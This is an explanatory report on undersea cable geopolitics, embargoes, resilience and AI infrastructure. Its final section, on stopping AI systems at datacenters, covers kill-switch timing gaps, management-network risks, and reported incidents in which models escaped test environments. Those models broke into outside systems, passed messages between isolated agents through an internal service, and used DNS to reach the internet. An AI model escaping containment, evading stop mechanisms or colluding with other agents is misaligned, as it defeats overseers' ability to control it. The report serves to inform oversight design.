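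According to Porcellacchia and colleagues, the United States banned cable links with Cuba after the 1959 revolution. Cuba relied on expensive, low-capacity satellite links and got its first fiber cable, from Venezuela, only in 2013. The United States lifted its ban in 2016, but in 2022 it refused on national security grounds to let Cuba connect to ARCOS-1, an American-owned cable. Refusing Cuba a connection was easier than disconnecting a country would be, because American companies had no Cuban traffic to lose.

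### The cable wars of 1898 and 1914

During the Spanish-American War of 1898, the US Navy attacked the telegraph cables around Cuba and the Caribbean. Porcellacchia and colleagues count at least 19 attempted or successful cuts. The Americans left the cable between Cuba and Florida in place and censored its messages in Key West, where it landed. Madrid lost contact with Cuba and Puerto Rico and could no longer direct its forces there. A US Navy officer later concluded that "coal and cables" had mostly won the war.

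Britain prepared for years to cut Germany's cables, and in August 1914 the Royal Navy cut the main ones, which ran through the English Channel to France, Spain, the Azores, Tenerife and the United States. For the rest of the First World War, Germany had few ways to send messages or money overseas. Germany cut the Baltic cables that connected Britain and France with Russia, and later used submarines against cables in the Atlantic.

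Cutting Germany's cables also helped Britain intercept German messages, which now had to travel by radio, which anyone could receive, or through neutral countries whose cables passed through British-controlled hubs. British codebreakers obtained the Zimmermann Telegram this way. In it, Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. Its publication in early 1917 outraged Americans and may have hastened US entry into the war.

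Britain had already tried to deny others the use of cables without cutting them. From October 1899, during its war against the Boer republics in southern Africa, it banned telegrams in code or in foreign languages south of Aden and required such messages to go through London for approval. The ban also made it harder for France and Germany to communicate with their own African colonies. Both protested, then began to build their own cables.

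Navies mostly targeted the more important cables. In the two world wars, Britain and Germany attacked only about 15% of each other's cables around Europe and in the North Atlantic. Porcellacchia and colleagues modeled cable traffic in that period and found that a cable with traffic one standard deviation above average was over twice as likely to be cut in a given year.

### How much traffic crosses American cables

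Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that about 70% of global data flows now cross at least one US-owned cable, up from less than 20% in the early 1990s. Between 20 and 30% of flows cross at least one Chinese-owned cable. In 1900, British-controlled cables carried about 65% of telegraph messages.

For each flow in their model, the researchers check whether any cable on its route has an owner headquartered in a given country. A second American cable on the same route doesn't increase the American share, because control of one is enough to read or stop the data. The American and Chinese shares overlap, since a flow can cross both countries' cables and some cables have owners from both.

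These shares measure how much a state could watch. To estimate the harm from denial, the researchers simulate an embargo. They bar one country at a time from every cable with an American owner, leave all other countries' access unchanged, and let the barred country's data find new routes. They then convert the added delay into lost income:

> income loss ≈ η ÷ (ρ − 1) × −ln[sum over sources of: share of data × (new delay ÷ old delay)^(1 − ρ)]

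Here η is the response of output to data use, about 0.5% for each 1%. The other parameter, ρ, measures how easily firms replace data from one source with data from another, and the researchers put it between 2.5 and 3.5. Each source's share also takes its delay into account. Suppose a country gets 80% of its data at home and 20% from abroad, and ρ is 2.5. The loss depends on what happens to the foreign data:

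| Effect of the embargo on foreign data | Loss of income |
|---|---|
| Takes 10% longer to arrive | 0.9% |
| Takes 50% longer to arrive | 3% |
| Cannot arrive at all | 7% |

In the simulations, an American embargo does the most harm in Central and South America, where most cables have an American owner. A Chinese embargo does less harm overall and mainly affects China's Asian neighbors and some African countries. Cuba, which had few neighbors to connect to, fits the same pattern.

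### Whether an owner can deny access

The simulation assumes that a government can close every cable in which one of its companies has a stake. A company's stake gives its government less power than that in several ways.

Many cables have several owners. If an American company holds one of a cable's 16 fiber pairs, a US government order could close that pair, but the other owners could keep using theirs. The simulation would remove the whole cable. The same simplification affects the 70% estimate less seriously, because even a minority owner may be able to help an intelligence agency reach the equipment.

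The owners are also companies, so the government needs legal authority to give them orders. The emergency powers that American presidents use for sanctions do not cover personal communications or informational materials. In 2020, federal judges relied on this limit when they blocked orders against the video app TikTok. A president therefore could not simply order Google to stop carrying Brazil's e-mail, though Congress could change the law.

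An embargo would also be hard to enforce. A carrier in a barred country could buy capacity from one in a neighboring country, and its data would be mixed with other customers' data. SWIFT could exclude Iranian banks because each message names the banks involved. Internet traffic carries addresses too, but a reseller can hide them inside encrypted connections.

In other ways, the United States has more power than ownership suggests. It can act at landing stations on its own soil, whoever owns the cable. American sanctions can also reach foreign companies that depend on the US financial system, so a foreign cable owner might refuse a customer even if no order legally requires it to. On balance, the simulated losses probably overstate the effect of a quick embargo by the United States alone and are more realistic for one that its allies join.

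### Deciding which cables may land

A state has much firmer control over cables that do not exist yet. As Frazier explains, every company that wants to land a cable in the United States needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator. The process has four main steps:

1. The company applies to the FCC and describes the cable, its owners and its landing points.
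2. The FCC sends certain applications to a group of agencies known as Team Telecom, led by the Justice Department with Homeland Security and Defense.
3. Team Telecom considers whether the license would threaten national security or law enforcement. It may ask the company to sign an agreement that limits the risk.
4. The FCC grants the license, usually with conditions, or refuses it. It can later revoke a license if the owner breaks the conditions.

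Frazier notes that critics find the decisions hard to predict because Team Telecom's standards seem to shift. This uncertainty matters because companies complete only about half of the undersea cables they announce.

In 2025 the FCC rewrote its submarine cable rules for the first time in 25 years. Under its *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), the FCC presumes that it should refuse a license for any cable that would land in a "foreign adversary" country, a category that includes China and Russia. The same presumption applies to applicants that such a country controls and to companies that have lost an American telecom license on security grounds. Applicants can try to overcome it. The rules also place restrictions on leasing cable capacity to companies under adversary control and ban equipment on a government list of security risks. The FCC said the changes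 would help the United States secure "AI dominance".

The FCC extended the rules in June 2026. Companies that rent fiber in someone else's cable often install their own terminal equipment, and they did not need a license because they did not own the cable. The final order requires one, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026). The FCC's draft order, *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), would grant the license automatically to most companies but not to those under adversary control. The draft would also ban major equipment from manufacturers under adversary control, and outside contractors that could access the cable's systems from an adversary country.

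In return, the draft would normally let applications that met ten security standards skip the Team Telecom review. To qualify, a cable owner would have to avoid connecting to adversary cables, accept outside audits and forbid its customers to make new capacity deals with companies under adversary control. The owner would then police its customers on the government's behalf, an institutional arrangement of the kind Farrell and Newman thought the United States lacked in 2019. But the draft covers only cables that land in the United States, so a Google cable between South America and Europe would need no American landing license.

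### Contracts, suppliers and permits

Governments also influence cables that serve other countries, mostly by financing them. In 2018 Australia paid for a cable to Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands so that they would not use one already contracted to Huawei Marine, a Chinese supplier. In 2021 the World Bank canceled a tender for a cable in Micronesia after the United States objected to the likely winner, HMN Tech, formerly Huawei Marine. The United States, Japan and Australia then financed the cable and hired NEC, a Japanese company, to build it.

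HMN Tech also lost the contract for SeaMeWe-6 after the US government intervened, and SubCom, an American supplier, got the work. The three Chinese state carriers then left the project and responded to the US pressure by starting a rival cable, which HMN Tech is to build with state subsidies.

Europe has relied more on funding and shared commitments. In 2024 the EU, the United States, Japan and other governments pledged to use "secure and verifiable" suppliers. The European Commission's 2026 list of priority cables includes two Arctic routes to Asia, which public and private investors would build for an estimated €4.3 billion. EU countries issue their own landing permits, so the Commission, unlike the FCC, cannot refuse a cable. Australia and Japan have informal bans on Chinese suppliers.

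China makes more use of permits. It has withheld permission for cable work in parts of the South China Sea that it claims, which delayed SJC2, a cable between Singapore and Japan, by several years. A coastal state can also use permits to delay the repair of a cable that breaks in waters it controls or claims, and call the delay routine paperwork. Outsiders would struggle to tell the difference, because ordinary bureaucracy already holds up many repairs.

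A repair ship's flag can also matter. Frazier warns that American companies may have to call Chinese ships to fix cables that carry sensitive data, and that foreign ships may repair their own country's cables first. He wants Congress to pay for an American repair fleet and to require every licensed cable owner to have a repair contract of at least ten years.

### Leverage over AI hosted abroad

A country that hosts a foreign company's AI datacenter has the chips on its territory, but the states where the chips, the cloud company and the model come from can all set conditions.

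The United States can set conditions before the chips leave the country. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved selling G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips each, provided that the companies met security and reporting requirements. After delivery, the United States can stop further sales, replacement parts and technical support, but chips already running continue to work.

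A cloud company's home government has leverage as long as the company runs the datacenter. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Sanctions can also interrupt service. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft cut off Nayara's e-mail and other services. The cutoff did not involve India's international cables. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

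The developer can also refuse customers itself. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its Claude models, wherever those companies operate. A developer can easily enforce such a rule when the model runs on its own servers, but cannot enforce it when anyone can download the model's weights.

The host state also has leverage, because it can cut off the datacenter's power, seize the building or forbid the company to send data abroad. A foreign company that has spent billions of dollars on a campus will not want to lose it, so its home government may hesitate to shut the service down.

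### What cables add to control over AI

For a state that can withhold chips, cloud accounts and models, cables are a poor way to deny AI to a rival:

| Measure | Effect on the rival's AI | Speed | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling chips | Limits growth; existing chips keep running | Months to years | The chip maker |
| Close cloud accounts | Stops work on the closed accounts | Minutes to days | The cloud company |
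| Withdraw a hosted model | Stops that model; users can switch to others | Minutes to days | The developer |
| Refuse a new cable | Limits future traffic | Years | Owners and other users of the cable |
| Deny access to existing cables | Little for text until almost no capacity is left | Days or longer | The rival's whole economy |

A partial embargo would hardly affect text from AI models. If an embargo cut 99% of Taiwan's 83 Tbps of cable capacity, the remaining 830 Gbps could still stream about 250 million tokens a second, enough for 5 million people to receive answers at once.

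Cables matter more where a state has no authority over the AI company. Washington cannot make a Chinese AI company close an account, so it might try to block the route to the company's servers instead. But if the company publishes the weights, users abroad need only one copy of the model and enough chips to run it. A cable embargo would be more effective against training spread across several countries. Training the largest models synchronously across an ocean would need more capacity than any one cable offers, so a state could prevent it by refusing a few licenses. Low-communication training would need much less capacity and be harder to stop.

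Licensing can also influence where companies build datacenters. A site that serves foreign users needs several cables, and a developer will avoid a country that cannot get them. The FCC's presumption against licensing cables to adversary countries therefore steers future datacenters toward countries on good terms with the United States. This influence takes years to work, so the government cannot use it in a crisis that lasts a week.

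A state may gain more from monitoring cable traffic than from blocking it. Around 2013, leaked documents showed that the NSA was tapping the private fiber links between Google's and Yahoo's datacenters. Links like these now carry training data, copies of model weights and users' conversations. Google and others have since encrypted them, so a tap no longer gives direct access to the content. It can still reveal who is communicating, when and how much, which could show that two sites are sharing a training run. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that the size and timing of encrypted chatbot replies can sometimes reveal their topic. Several AI companies responded by adding random data to disguise these patterns.

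### Why denial has been rare

A country facing an embargo can reroute its data, so embargoes work best against places with few other connections. But the new route may pass through another state that can read the traffic, as happened to Germany after 1914. The state imposing the embargo may then gain more from monitoring the diverted data than from the loss of the original connection.

An embargo also harms the state that imposes it. Porcellacchia and colleagues' embargo maps include only the target's losses, not the income that American cable owners, cloud companies and AI developers would lose or the damage to their reputation with customers elsewhere. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* points out that the largest cable investors are also among the biggest AI companies. An American embargo on Latin America would therefore cut those companies off from people who pay to use their models.

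The longest-lasting drawback of using this control is that other states build networks of their own. Farrell and Newman think American power over global networks is most at risk if allies, especially in Western Europe, decide that Washington is abusing it, because they can build alternatives. After the United States threatened in 2018 to have Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT again, Germany's foreign minister proposed separate European payment channels. China already has its own cable supplier and can finance rival routes.

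Owning a cable does not protect it, however. In 1900 Germany opened its own direct cable from Emden to New York to avoid depending on Britain, but its cables to America still ran through the English Channel, within reach of the Royal Navy. China's rival to SeaMeWe-6 would probably have a similar weakness, since the usual sea route from Asia to Europe passes through the Strait of Malacca and the Red Sea.

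## Ways to make the network harder to interrupt

Most protective measures work better against single accidents than against an attacker who can strike several places at once. Some also take much longer to put in place than others. A satellite terminal can arrive within days, but a new ocean cable takes years.

### New routes

Companies are spending more on undersea cables than they have in at least a decade. TeleGeography's *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026* forecasts nearly 40 new cables in 2026, worth about $6 billion, up from about 15 worth $3.2 billion in 2025. Some of the 2026 cables will be late. *Meta is building one of the world's biggest undersea cable networks* (LaForge, 2026) counts more than 20 undersea projects backed by Meta.

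Several new systems avoid contested waters:

| Cable | Route | What it avoids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifrost | Singapore to the United States through Indonesia | South China Sea | In service since October 2025 |
| Echo | Singapore to California through Indonesia and Guam | South China Sea | California to Guam in service |
| Waterworth | 50,000 km, mainly between the United States and the Southern Hemisphere | Red Sea and South China Sea | Planned |
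| Blue-Raman | Europe to India | Egypt | Delayed in the Red Sea |
| Far North Fiber | Europe to Japan through the Northwest Passage | All the southern straits | Planned for 2029 |

Detours cost more and are slow to build. Porcellacchia and colleagues report that Bifrost and Echo are longer and more expensive than the direct routes they replaced. Google and Meta announced Echo in 2021, and it reached Singapore only in mid-2026, according to w.media's *Echo subsea cable lands in Singapore bypassing South China Sea* (2026). SubTel Forum reports that work on the full route continues.

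A cable that avoids one dangerous place may still pass through another. Blue-Raman bypasses Egypt but not the Red Sea. Meta told Insurance Journal (2025) that "geopolitical risk" was one reason the southern Red Sea section of its 2Africa cable was still missing after five years. According to Tom's Hardware, 2Africa's Gulf branch was a good substitute for the Red Sea until the war with Iran stopped work on it. Nikolich and Gallo note that Polar Connect, a planned 10,000 km cable from Sweden across the Arctic to Japan and North America, would run close to Svalbard, where Russia practiced disabling cables.

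Sellers also use "diversity" loosely. Telecompaper's *Exa announces new transatlantic cable between New Jersey, Somerset* describes a cable planned for 2029 as adding route diversity, but it will start in one of the most crowded landing areas in the United States and cross a sea passage west of Britain that already has about 20 cables.

New cables also concentrate more traffic in one place. *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026) describes Petal, a Meta cable between France and the United States that should carry 1,000 Tbps from 2029, twice as much as the best Atlantic cable today. Each fiber will have two cores, or separate paths for light, so 24 fiber pairs can carry as much as 48 single-core pairs. Petal will need less material than two 500 Tbps cables, but a single anchor could cut it. If that happened when it was full, its users would need 1,000 Tbps of spare capacity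 elsewhere.

### How investment responds to tension

Governments and companies have long built more cables when relations between countries worsened. Before 1899, countries other than Britain laid few undersea cables. After the cable cutting of 1898 and Britain's censorship in the Boer War, France, Germany and the United States built many more for about a decade, with government support and often along routes that Britain dominated.

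Porcellacchia and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds from 1850 to 2025. For each corridor and year, they compared the length of new cable with the expected traffic, the existing cables and the number of militarized disputes worldwide, averaged over five years. They left out the two world wars. Each additional dispute went with about 6% more new cable. A typical swing in tension, one standard deviation or about eight disputes, went with about 60% more:

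> e^(0.058 × 8.3) − 1 ≈ 0.6

This evidence is weaker than a sample of 2,703 observations would normally provide, because the number of disputes is the same for every corridor in a given year. The test in effect compares about 160 years, and anything else that changed over those years could explain part of the result. A second test compares countries as well as years. The same rise in tension went with 47% more building by countries on good terms with the leading power, first Britain and then the United States, and 122% more by countries on bad terms with it. That fits the idea that countries build cables to escape a rival's control. Neither test measures whether the new cables made anyone safer.

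### Proving that two routes are separate

A company that already plans to buy a second link can often get more protection from it by making sure it shares nothing with the first. Suppose each link is out of service 1% of the time. If the outages are independent, both links are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each link's downtime comes from a trench they share, both are down together for about 9.5 hours a year.

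The overlap audit by Sahoo and Acharya found that outsiders cannot detect most shared trenches, so the proof has to come from the carrier. A buyer would need:

- surveyed maps of both links from end to end, including trenches, exchange buildings and landing stations
- the name of every company whose fiber the carrier rents along the way
- the power supply of each building and amplifier hut
- a contractual promise to keep the links apart, with notice before the carrier moves either one
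- a test in which the carrier switches off one link while the buyer measures how much bandwidth remains

The last item matters most for synchronous training, because an alternate route may exist but have too little capacity. The contractual promise matters because a map becomes outdated when the carrier rearranges its network.

Asking carriers to show that two links follow separate routes costs little, but carriers treat their routes as trade secrets, and a small customer cannot make them disclose the maps. A regulator could collect the maps and tell buyers only whether two links overlap. However, the collected maps would show which trenches are most crowded, and an attacker would want that information too. TeleGeography recommends that governments promote route diversity through faster permits and better planning of seabed use, but does not propose a way to prove that diversity to customers.

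### Burial, armor and monitoring

Crews bury cables 1 to 3 m deep near the shore. TeleGeography estimates that buried cable makes up 12% of the world's cable length but accounts for 60% of the time and cost of installation at sea. A buried kilometer therefore costs about 11 times as much to install as an unburied one.

Burying cables is probably one reason faults per kilometer have fallen, and it protects best against fishing gear. A large ship's anchor can still break a buried cable, and no amount of steel armor will stop a heavy enough anchor. Some analysts quoted in *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* suspect that reports of a Chinese deep-sea cable cutter were partly for show, and such reports could push Western governments into requiring expensive extra armor.

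Monitoring can detect a ship before it reaches a cable. Authorities mostly follow ships' AIS transponder signals, but a crew can switch these off. The cable can also act as a sensor. Equipment on shore sends laser pulses into a fiber, and tiny imperfections in the glass scatter some of the light back. A vibration stretches the glass slightly and changes the returning light, and the delay before that light returns shows where the vibration is. Operators can use this to detect a propeller, a falling anchor or a cable rubbing against a rock. The simplest equipment reaches only as far as the first amplifier, usually less than 100 km, but this range includes the coastal waters where 43% of faults happen.

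A warning helps only if someone can act on it quickly. If a ship's anchor drops 5 km from a cable while the ship is moving toward it at 15 km per hour, the ship reaches the cable in 20 minutes. Some operators hesitate to install sensors because the data would reveal ship movements, possibly including military ones, and could complicate their permits. TeleGeography wants governments to state what they will allow.

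Governments are paying for some monitoring themselves. Britain will spend £90 million on drones, sensors and AI to watch for Russian activity under the North Atlantic, according to MarineLink's *Britain Invests $121m in Defense Systems to Counter Subsea Russian Threats* (2026).

The evidence that enforcement works is mixed. Taiwan raised the maximum penalty for illegal sand dredging to seven years in prison in 2021, and the number of dredging vessels fell from 3,991 in 2020 to 224 in 2022. TeleGeography cites this as a success, since dredging had been a major threat to the Matsu Islands' cables. But both cables broke in February 2023, after most of the dredgers had left.

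### Ships, spare parts and permits

An additional repair ship helps most where ships are already busy. By the queueing formula given earlier, if a ship is busy 80% of the time and takes 10 days per repair, owners wait 40 days on average. If a second ship takes half of the faults, each ship is busy 40% of the time and the average wait falls to about 7 days. In the earlier example of five simultaneous cuts among eight cables that were 80% full, a second ship would end the shortage on day 20 instead of day 32. In the first two weeks, neither ship could do more than the repairs already under way.

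The European Union has begun to pay for such reserves. In November 2026 it awarded €9.5 million to Merikarhu, a Baltic project that will store sets of repair equipment in ports or shipyards. Crews must be able to install a set on a ship within three days of the ship's arrival, according to the European Commission's *€9.5 million EU support for fast emergency repair*. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency leads the project with Swedish and Estonian partners, and the total budget is about €19 million (Teige 2026, *EU Funds Backup for Baltic Cable Repairs*). A second program offers €40 million for the Mediterranean, the Atlantic and the EU's remote territories.

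This equipment shortens the wait for a ship, but a repair still requires permits, matching spare cable and people trained to join fibers. Repairs in the Baltic were already quick, so Merikarhu will be most useful if several cables fail together or the commercial ships are busy elsewhere.

The United States has less in reserve. The Navy retired its cable ship *Zeus* in 2025, so the government no longer operates one. Nikolich and Gallo want more money for the Cable Security Fleet, a federal program that supports privately owned ships, and a federal authority that could decide which cables to repair first during a war. In the northern Pacific, American companies rely partly on S.B. Submarine Systems, a Shanghai company controlled by a Chinese state-owned group. The company has repaired cables belonging to Google and Meta, but Beijing could keep its ships in port during a conflict over Taiwan.

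TeleGeography opposes any rule that only American-flagged ships may repair American cables, because too few exist and the rule would lengthen every repair. Paying for additional American ships would avoid this problem, since cable owners could still use foreign ones. Crews and insurance are harder to arrange than ships, so a government that wants repairs done in wartime has to cover the risk itself and probably provide an escort.

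Faster permits for cable work cost almost nothing. Bills in Congress would remove duplicate permits for work in federally protected waters, and American diplomats could ask other countries to exempt repair ships from cargo, crew and customs rules. Britain lets crews start emergency repairs and notify the authorities afterwards, which shows that a coastal state can speed up repairs safely. But permit reform doesn't help where the coastal state is hostile or has lost control of its waters. Some damaged Red Sea cables have no prospect of a repair permit because of the conflict in Yemen.

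### What satellites can replace

A single modern cable can carry more than 500 Tbps. The whole Starlink network had passed 600 Tbps by the end of 2025, according to om.co's *The Rocket That Runs on Broadband* (2026), so the common claim that one cable can carry more than all of Starlink is no longer strictly true. The Petal cable should make it true again in 2029, unless Starlink has outgrown it by then. Starlink's *Progress 2025* reports that the network added more than 270 Tbps in 2025 alone.

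Total satellite capacity overstates how useful satellites would be in an emergency, because a country can use only those overhead. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that Starlink could offer Taiwan a few hundred Gbps at most, compared with the 83 Tbps of its cables. Taiwan does not have Starlink service because talks with SpaceX broke down over a law requiring a local partner to own the majority of the service. Taiwan's other satellite links carry about 2 Gbps and serve mainly government emergency communications.

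Larger satellites, and more of them, could change this. SpaceX launched the first 26 of its V3 satellites in September 2026. Each should carry 1 Tbps, about 11 times as much as the current model, though CircleID's *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship* notes that this is a design figure. SpaceX has also asked for permission to launch 100,000 satellites (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*), about 11 times the number now in orbit. If both increases translated fully into local capacity, Taiwan's few hundred Gbps of satellite capacity would become tens of Tbps, comparable to the capacity of its cables. Limited radio spectrum would probably keep the real figure well below that.

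For now, the most useful satellite link for a cut-off community is a shared ground station with 10 Gbps in each direction. Starlink had 20 of these at the end of 2025. One kept critical services in Nome, Alaska, connected for months after the town's undersea cable broke in January 2025. Such a station could support some kinds of AI work:

| AI use | What one 10 Gbps station could do |
|---|---|
| Streamed chat | Serve about 57,000 people at once |
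| Video analysis | Handle about 960 short videos a second |
| Copying a model the size of Kimi K3 | Finish in about 75 minutes |
| Low-communication training of a 12-billion-parameter model | Connect a site, which needs 2 to 5 Gbps |
| Low-communication training of a 72-trillion-parameter model | Supply less than 1% of the 1.5 Tbps a site needs |
| Synchronous training of a model the size of Kimi K3 | Take about 75 minutes for each exchange |

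These figures assume that nobody else uses the station, although hospitals, banks and phone companies would need it too. A satellite service can also depend on cables. The ground station on Svalbard, which serves Europe, the United States and Japan, relies on the islands' two cables to the mainland. Starlink is less exposed because its satellites can pass data to one another by laser and send it down to an undamaged station. But a country that relies on Starlink depends on one company's consent, which makes that company a chokepoint. TeleGeography also estimates that moving data by satellite costs 2,800 times as much as moving it by cable.

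### Keeping copies close to users

A local copy of a model can keep answering users when foreign links fail, and its main cost is the chips. At the earlier rate of 500 tokens a second per kilowatt, a service that produces a million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 people at once, needs 2 megawatts. That would cost about $60 million at Stargate UAE's price of about $30 million per megawatt. If the chips also serve local users in normal times, the extra cost of the protection is much smaller.

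Local copies of a model protect only inference, and they may still depend on logins and management systems abroad. A hosting contract should therefore specify which functions continue during an outage and for how long, require a test with the site disconnected, and ensure that local staff can stop the model.

Each copy also gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. A developer may therefore refuse to put its strongest model in a small country's datacenter, leaving users there to fall back on a weaker model or one with public weights.

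### Who should pay

The cable industry argues against new government requirements on the grounds that owners already have every reason to protect their cables. Downtime costs a carrier contract penalties and costs Google or Meta advertising revenue. As evidence, TeleGeography notes that the United States had 30 undersea cables in 2000 and now has 96, with landings spread much more widely along the Atlantic coast. It warns that burdensome rules could drive investors elsewhere, and notes that the American share of cross-border data flows has fallen from 43% to 25% since 2005. That share would also have fallen if networks in other regions had grown faster, so the decline doesn't show that regulation is driving investors away. TeleGeography sells data to the industry and based its recommendations on interviews with people who work in it.

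*Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* argues for public funding and joint planning. It cites Australia, which announced support for five Pacific cable projects between 2018 and 2023, though only one was complete and two were under construction when the article appeared. It also recommends that governments near dangerous waters pay for regional repair centers, and suggests drawing on Japanese and South Korean shipyards.

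Both sides can be right because they are considering different kinds of interruption. A company will pay for a second route because staying online through an accident keeps its customers. But no company earns anything from a repair ship kept idle for years in case of war, or from a cable to an island with too few customers. New private routes also help other users less than you would expect from their total capacity, because cloud and content companies are building much of that capacity for their own use, according to TeleGeography. Lehdonvirta and Mikelsaar (2025) write that Waterworth's extra resilience will benefit Meta and "potentially" others who lease capacity on it.

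AI companies can easily afford to run their own links along separate routes, since the fiber for even the largest training run costs a small fraction of what the chips cost. Customers such as hospitals and ministries cannot inspect those links, so a government could require providers to prove that the routes are separate, or to keep a working local copy, before public services may depend on those providers. Public money would do more good if spent on repair ships, war-risk insurance and connections for isolated places, which private owners have little reason to fund.

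## Stopping an AI system at its own datacenters

An operator who wants to stop an AI system in its own buildings does not have to damage anything. It controls the software, the routers and the power supply, and each gives it a different way to intervene:

| Action | What halts | What keeps running | Time to take effect | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model's output | Answers to users; an agent's next move | Programs an agent has already started; training that generates no text | Up to 35 seconds at OpenAI | Seconds, once someone approves it |
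| Stop the jobs | Training and other programs on the chosen machines | Other jobs; copies at other sites | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours, from a saved copy |
| Disconnect the site | Traffic in and out | All computing inside | Seconds | Minutes, if logins still work |
| Cut the power | Everything in the building | Copies at other sites | Seconds, once staff reach the switches | Hours to days |

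The 35 seconds is OpenAI's own figure. The other times are rough estimates, and they assume that the command reaches the site.

### Output, jobs and power

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop the models' output. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that the monitoring system stops a job by sending its ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. Because this software stores permissions briefly to avoid checking every time, a stopped job can continue for up to 35 seconds.

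In 35 seconds, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second can produce 1,750 tokens, enough for several commands. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematical problem, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. A group of that size could write 17.5 million tokens in the same time.

Without the model's output, an agent cannot choose its next step, but programs it has already started on other machines keep running. Reinforcement learning would soon run out of new attempts to learn from. A check on output requests would not stop training that only reads text and adjusts weights, because that training makes no such requests.

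To stop that kind of run, the operator has to end the jobs themselves, which also ends any programs an agent has left on the same machines. The operator can order a final save first and lose almost no work. Without that final save, a run that saves every 30 minutes loses about 15 minutes of work on average.

Cutting the power is the only action that works even if an intruder or a model has taken over the site's software. Disconnecting the grid is not enough, because batteries and then generators keep the site running. Staff have to cut the supply at a point after the generators, as firefighters did at Amazon's datacenter in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. At a gigawatt site, staff would have to switch off one hall at a time, because losing such a large customer at once could disturb the grid. Data on disks survives, but data in the chips' memory is lost. To restart, staff bring back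 cooling, networks and storage before the chips, and replace parts that fail to start.

### What a disconnected site can still do

Cutting a site's links stops communication but leaves the computers running, which is enough when the harm happens outside the site. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If OpenAI had closed its research site's outside links, the models could not have sent any more commands. OpenAI would still have had to deal with what they had already taken over, because the attack involved compromised accounts on four services, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

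Disconnection would not have stopped the part of the same incident that took place inside OpenAI. The models also compromised some of the company's research systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that they wrote files to Artifactory, an internal service for distributing software, and used it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They needed no internet connection for that, although they later reached the internet through the same service.

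OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access. An emergency order to disconnect such a training site from the internet would affect the run only if the run also used links to other sites.

A disconnected site can still do a lot of computing. The 200 megawatts of capacity now complete at the UAE–US AI Campus could produce about 8.6 trillion tokens a day. If the operator has also lost its own connection, nobody outside the site can read them.

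Operators can also be wrong about whether a site is disconnected. On September 20, an OpenAI agent on a search task found that DNS still worked in its supposedly closed environment, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real outside systems because of a mistake in the network settings, as 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company then had its strongest models attack its own barriers, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

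Closing the physical links is more reliable than filtering the traffic on them. But the operator also depends on those links.

### Getting the stop command through

An operator needs a network connection to stop jobs remotely. If it closes a site's main link before stopping the jobs there, it may have no way left to stop them.

In October 2021, a maintenance command accidentally disconnected Facebook's datacenters from one another. The company's DNS servers could no longer reach the datacenters, so they withdrew the routes that users needed to reach the DNS servers. Facebook said its separate management network had also failed. Engineers had to travel to the datacenters, where strict physical security delayed them, and the outage lasted about six hours.

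Most servers contain a small management computer that can switch the machine off even when its main software has crashed. An operator can connect these computers to a separate network and reach it through a different carrier. A slow connection, such as a satellite terminal, is enough because a stop command takes only a few kilobytes. The management link has to be separate from the main one, because a single failure can disable both if they run through the same trench or need the same login system.

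A management network is also a risk, because a model with access to it could switch off the machines monitoring the model or restart ones that staff had stopped. Staff on site are the last resort, and they need the authority to act without calling headquarters, because the phones may depend on the failed network.

Another solution is to make the system stop when it stops receiving a signal. OpenAI designed Control Room so that the software rejects all output requests if Control Room breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. If a lost connection has the same effect, an operator could cut a site's link and its models would stop producing output within about 35 seconds.

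However, an ordinary cable fault could then also stop the site. With the slow standard router settings that Inam and colleagues tested, the site would lose its connection for more than two minutes before traffic moved to another route. Faster fault detection would avoid the interruption. An operator can avoid false alarms by lengthening the delay before the stop, but this would give an out-of-control system the same extra time.

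In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building this principle into the chips, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A chip would run only with a valid license. If licenses expired often and had to be renewed over the network, a disconnected site would eventually stop all computing, including training. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them.

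### What companies have built

OpenAI has published the most about its stop systems, largely because they failed in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it halted output for research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says staff then decided job by job which could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

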